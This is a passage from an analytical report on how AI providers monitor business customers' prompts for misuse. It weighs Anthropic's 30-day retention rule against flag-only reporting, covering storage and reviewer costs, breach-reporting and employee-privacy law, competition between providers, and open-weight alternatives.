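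Forrester also raises the possibility of government access, because the 30-day period matches one in a White House order about sharing new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence that anyone plans to share customers' prompts, since the order concerns the models themselves.

### Costs and duties that move to the customer

Storage is the cheapest part. Turow, Anthropic's safeguards head, told Metz that he expected the cloud company's fees for it to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. A rough calculation supports him. A million requests of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text. At typical list prices of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month and half a cent per thousand writes, the bank would pay around 10 cents for storage and $5 for writes. Agents may send requests a hundred times as long, but storing those would still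 cost only about $8 a month. (Repeated scans would add reading and decryption fees.)

Reviewers cost far more. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing the 509 flags from the bank's quiet month would take about 127 hours, or most of one full-time job. The earlier month's 1,090 flags would take about 273 hours. Severe alerts also need attention at night, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees working 40-hour weeks. A large bank already has a security team on duty at night, but a sixty-person law firm probably doesn't, so it would have to hire a monitoring company, which would add another outside reader.

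#### Knowing about a problem

An alert can also create legal duties. Under the GDPR, an organisation must generally report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. As with AI developers' incident reports, an unreviewed flag probably doesn't start either countdown. But once the bank's team confirms a theft of customer data, the bank may have to report it well before its seven-day EFS deadline.

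OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. Flag-only reporting would make it harder for these customers to claim later that they had not known about a problem. If a bank ignored three alerts about an account that was later used in a break-in, the victim's lawyers would ask why, and the provider would have a copy of the alerts. Some customers may therefore prefer a system that gives them less information. This is a poor reason to refuse monitoring, since the break-in does the same damage whether or not the customer knew about the problem, but a cautious legal department might still raise it.

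Storage creates legal risk too. Under zero data retention, the provider has no old prompts for anyone to demand. With EFS, the bank stores 30 days of prompts, and it may have to stop the automatic deletion if it expects a lawsuit. It is unclear how this would work for sealed records that the bank's staff cannot read directly.

#### Monitoring employees

The bank's employees may also ask the model about personal matters, such as a medical problem or a dispute with a manager. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court held that the national courts should have examined whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

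In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say when the company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. A classifier that compares an employee's requests with that person's usual ones would very likely count as such technology. US employers have more freedom, though New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

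These limits still apply when the content stays on the bank's servers. The problem may even become more personal, because a colleague reads the flagged prompt instead of a stranger at Anthropic. The bank could reduce the intrusion by hiding names until a reviewer confirms a flag, and by forbidding managers to use the alerts to judge performance.

### How much support there is

Anthropic's September announcement includes praise from Wells Fargo, Stripe, Snowflake and many others. Some describe a real benefit, including one that says EFS lets it use AI for sensitive client work where it could not before. These companies accept monitoring to get access to a better model, and many also want help detecting stolen logins and agents that go wrong.

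But the supporters mostly helped design the product. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. The page would not include a company that read the terms and went to a competitor. Several of the companies quoted, such as Snowflake and Factory, also sell products that use Claude, so they benefit when their own customers can use the strongest models.

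Stripe's support shows that a customer's endorsement reveals little about what it would prefer. In June, Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's transparency about data handling and retention, according to a copy of Anthropic's help page in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. In September, Stripe endorsed the replacement because the logs would stay in its own cloud account. Both statements can be sincere, but we can't infer from either whether Stripe would have accepted the 30-day rule permanently.

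Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites a representative survey of business customers. A useful survey would describe each monitoring term separately, because a firm might accept provider alerts about stolen logins but refuse alerts about its own staff. It would also have to include small firms and those that run models on-premise, whose views are mostly missing from public sources.

### What the provider stands to lose

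The provider gives up knowledge as well as control when it accepts flags without content. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and found 482 different sub-techniques. Nobody could identify those sub-techniques from 832 alerts labelled "cyberattack, high". The provider would know that attacks were happening but learn little about how to stop future ones.

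It is less clear how much the 30-day rule itself has helped. All the cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity through August, involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, the models under the rule, and cites the safeguards that limit what they will do in a cyberattack. The rule may also have discouraged attackers, or they may have had little time, since Fable 5 came out only in June. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The cases support Anthropic's claim that attacks spread over many requests, but none was caught through retention on the new models.

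#### Losing customers to a less demanding rival

A made-up example can illustrate the problem Anthropic described in its remark about competitors. Suppose two providers each earn $100 million a year from customers with strict confidentiality rules. If only one requires retention, it loses $30 million a year in business to the other. If both require it, each loses only $5 million, from customers who stop using such models.

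| | Rival requires retention | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Provider requires retention | $95 million | $70 million |
| Provider does not | $130 million | $100 million |

The provider earns more without the requirement, whatever its rival does. It would impose the requirement alone only if it valued the extra detection at more than $30 million. If each provider valued the extra detection at $20 million, neither would go first. Yet both would be better off with a shared requirement than with none, because each would give up only $5 million.

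Flag-only reporting reduces this problem by making monitoring less of a burden on the customer. If requiring flags without content drove away only $5 million of business, either provider could require them even if the other did not. A law that applied to every provider could have a similar effect, though customers could still switch to a model that nobody monitors.

#### Refusing to deploy

A provider can also decline to supply a model where it cannot run its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026) described such terms for classified work with the US defence department. OpenAI would supply its models only through a cloud and would run and update the classifiers itself. It would not install the models on *edge devices* (hardware in the field), where they might control lethal autonomous weapons. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances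 would stay involved.

OpenAI argued that this would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its three "red lines", which forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the department broke the contract, OpenAI could end it. The department thus accepted the involvement of the provider's own staff, which many banks reject, although OpenAI does not specify how much content those staff can read.

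This is OpenAI's own account, published while it was arguing that its terms were stronger than Anthropic's, and outsiders cannot check how the safeguards work on a classified system. OpenAI also has not always insisted on its own cloud, since its o3 model was running on Los Alamos's supercomputer in 2025. Still, the agreement shows that a provider may make control of the classifier a condition of supply, even for a very powerful customer. The provider might therefore refuse to sell the bank an on-premise model with flag-only reporting.

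### Using an open-weight model instead

The bank could then download an *open-weight* model, one with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The developer receives no requests or flags and cannot switch the model off. This removes the objections about the provider's staff, keys and definition of misuse, though a court could still demand whatever logs the bank kept.

If the bank ran an open-weight model itself, it would give up the strongest proprietary models. It would also have to provide the hardware, install its own updates and do without the provider's warnings about attacks seen elsewhere. It would still need monitoring, because a thief with a stolen login would be just as dangerous to the bank. It could run a guard model and send the flags only to its own security team.

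Customers can use different models for different work. The bank could use an open-weight model for unannounced deals and a monitored cloud model for ordinary programming. Customers can also stay with a proprietary model outside the retention rule, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it tested Opus 5. This is less disruptive than changing providers, but it leaves their traffic outside the 30-day log that Anthropic considers essential for its strongest models.

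How much misuse a provider detects depends on how many customers accept monitoring, as well as on the detection rate among them. Suppose harmful requests are spread evenly across all customers. If 60% of customers accept full retention and the provider detects 90% of the harmful requests among them, it detects 54% overall. If 85% accept flag-only reporting and the detection rate falls to 80%, it detects 68%. At these detection rates, flag-only reporting detects more misuse than full retention does with 60% acceptance, as long as more than 67.5% of customers accept it.

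Harmful requests are spread unevenly across customers. A front company set up to misuse a model has more reason to avoid monitoring than a bank does, and it could use an open-weight model whatever terms the provider offered. Monitoring the bank would still help catch thieves and insiders there, but it would not stop the front company. If open-weight models are much worse at planning break-ins, the front company has a reason to risk using a monitored model, but if they are nearly as good, flag-only reporting mainly protects the customers who agree to it.
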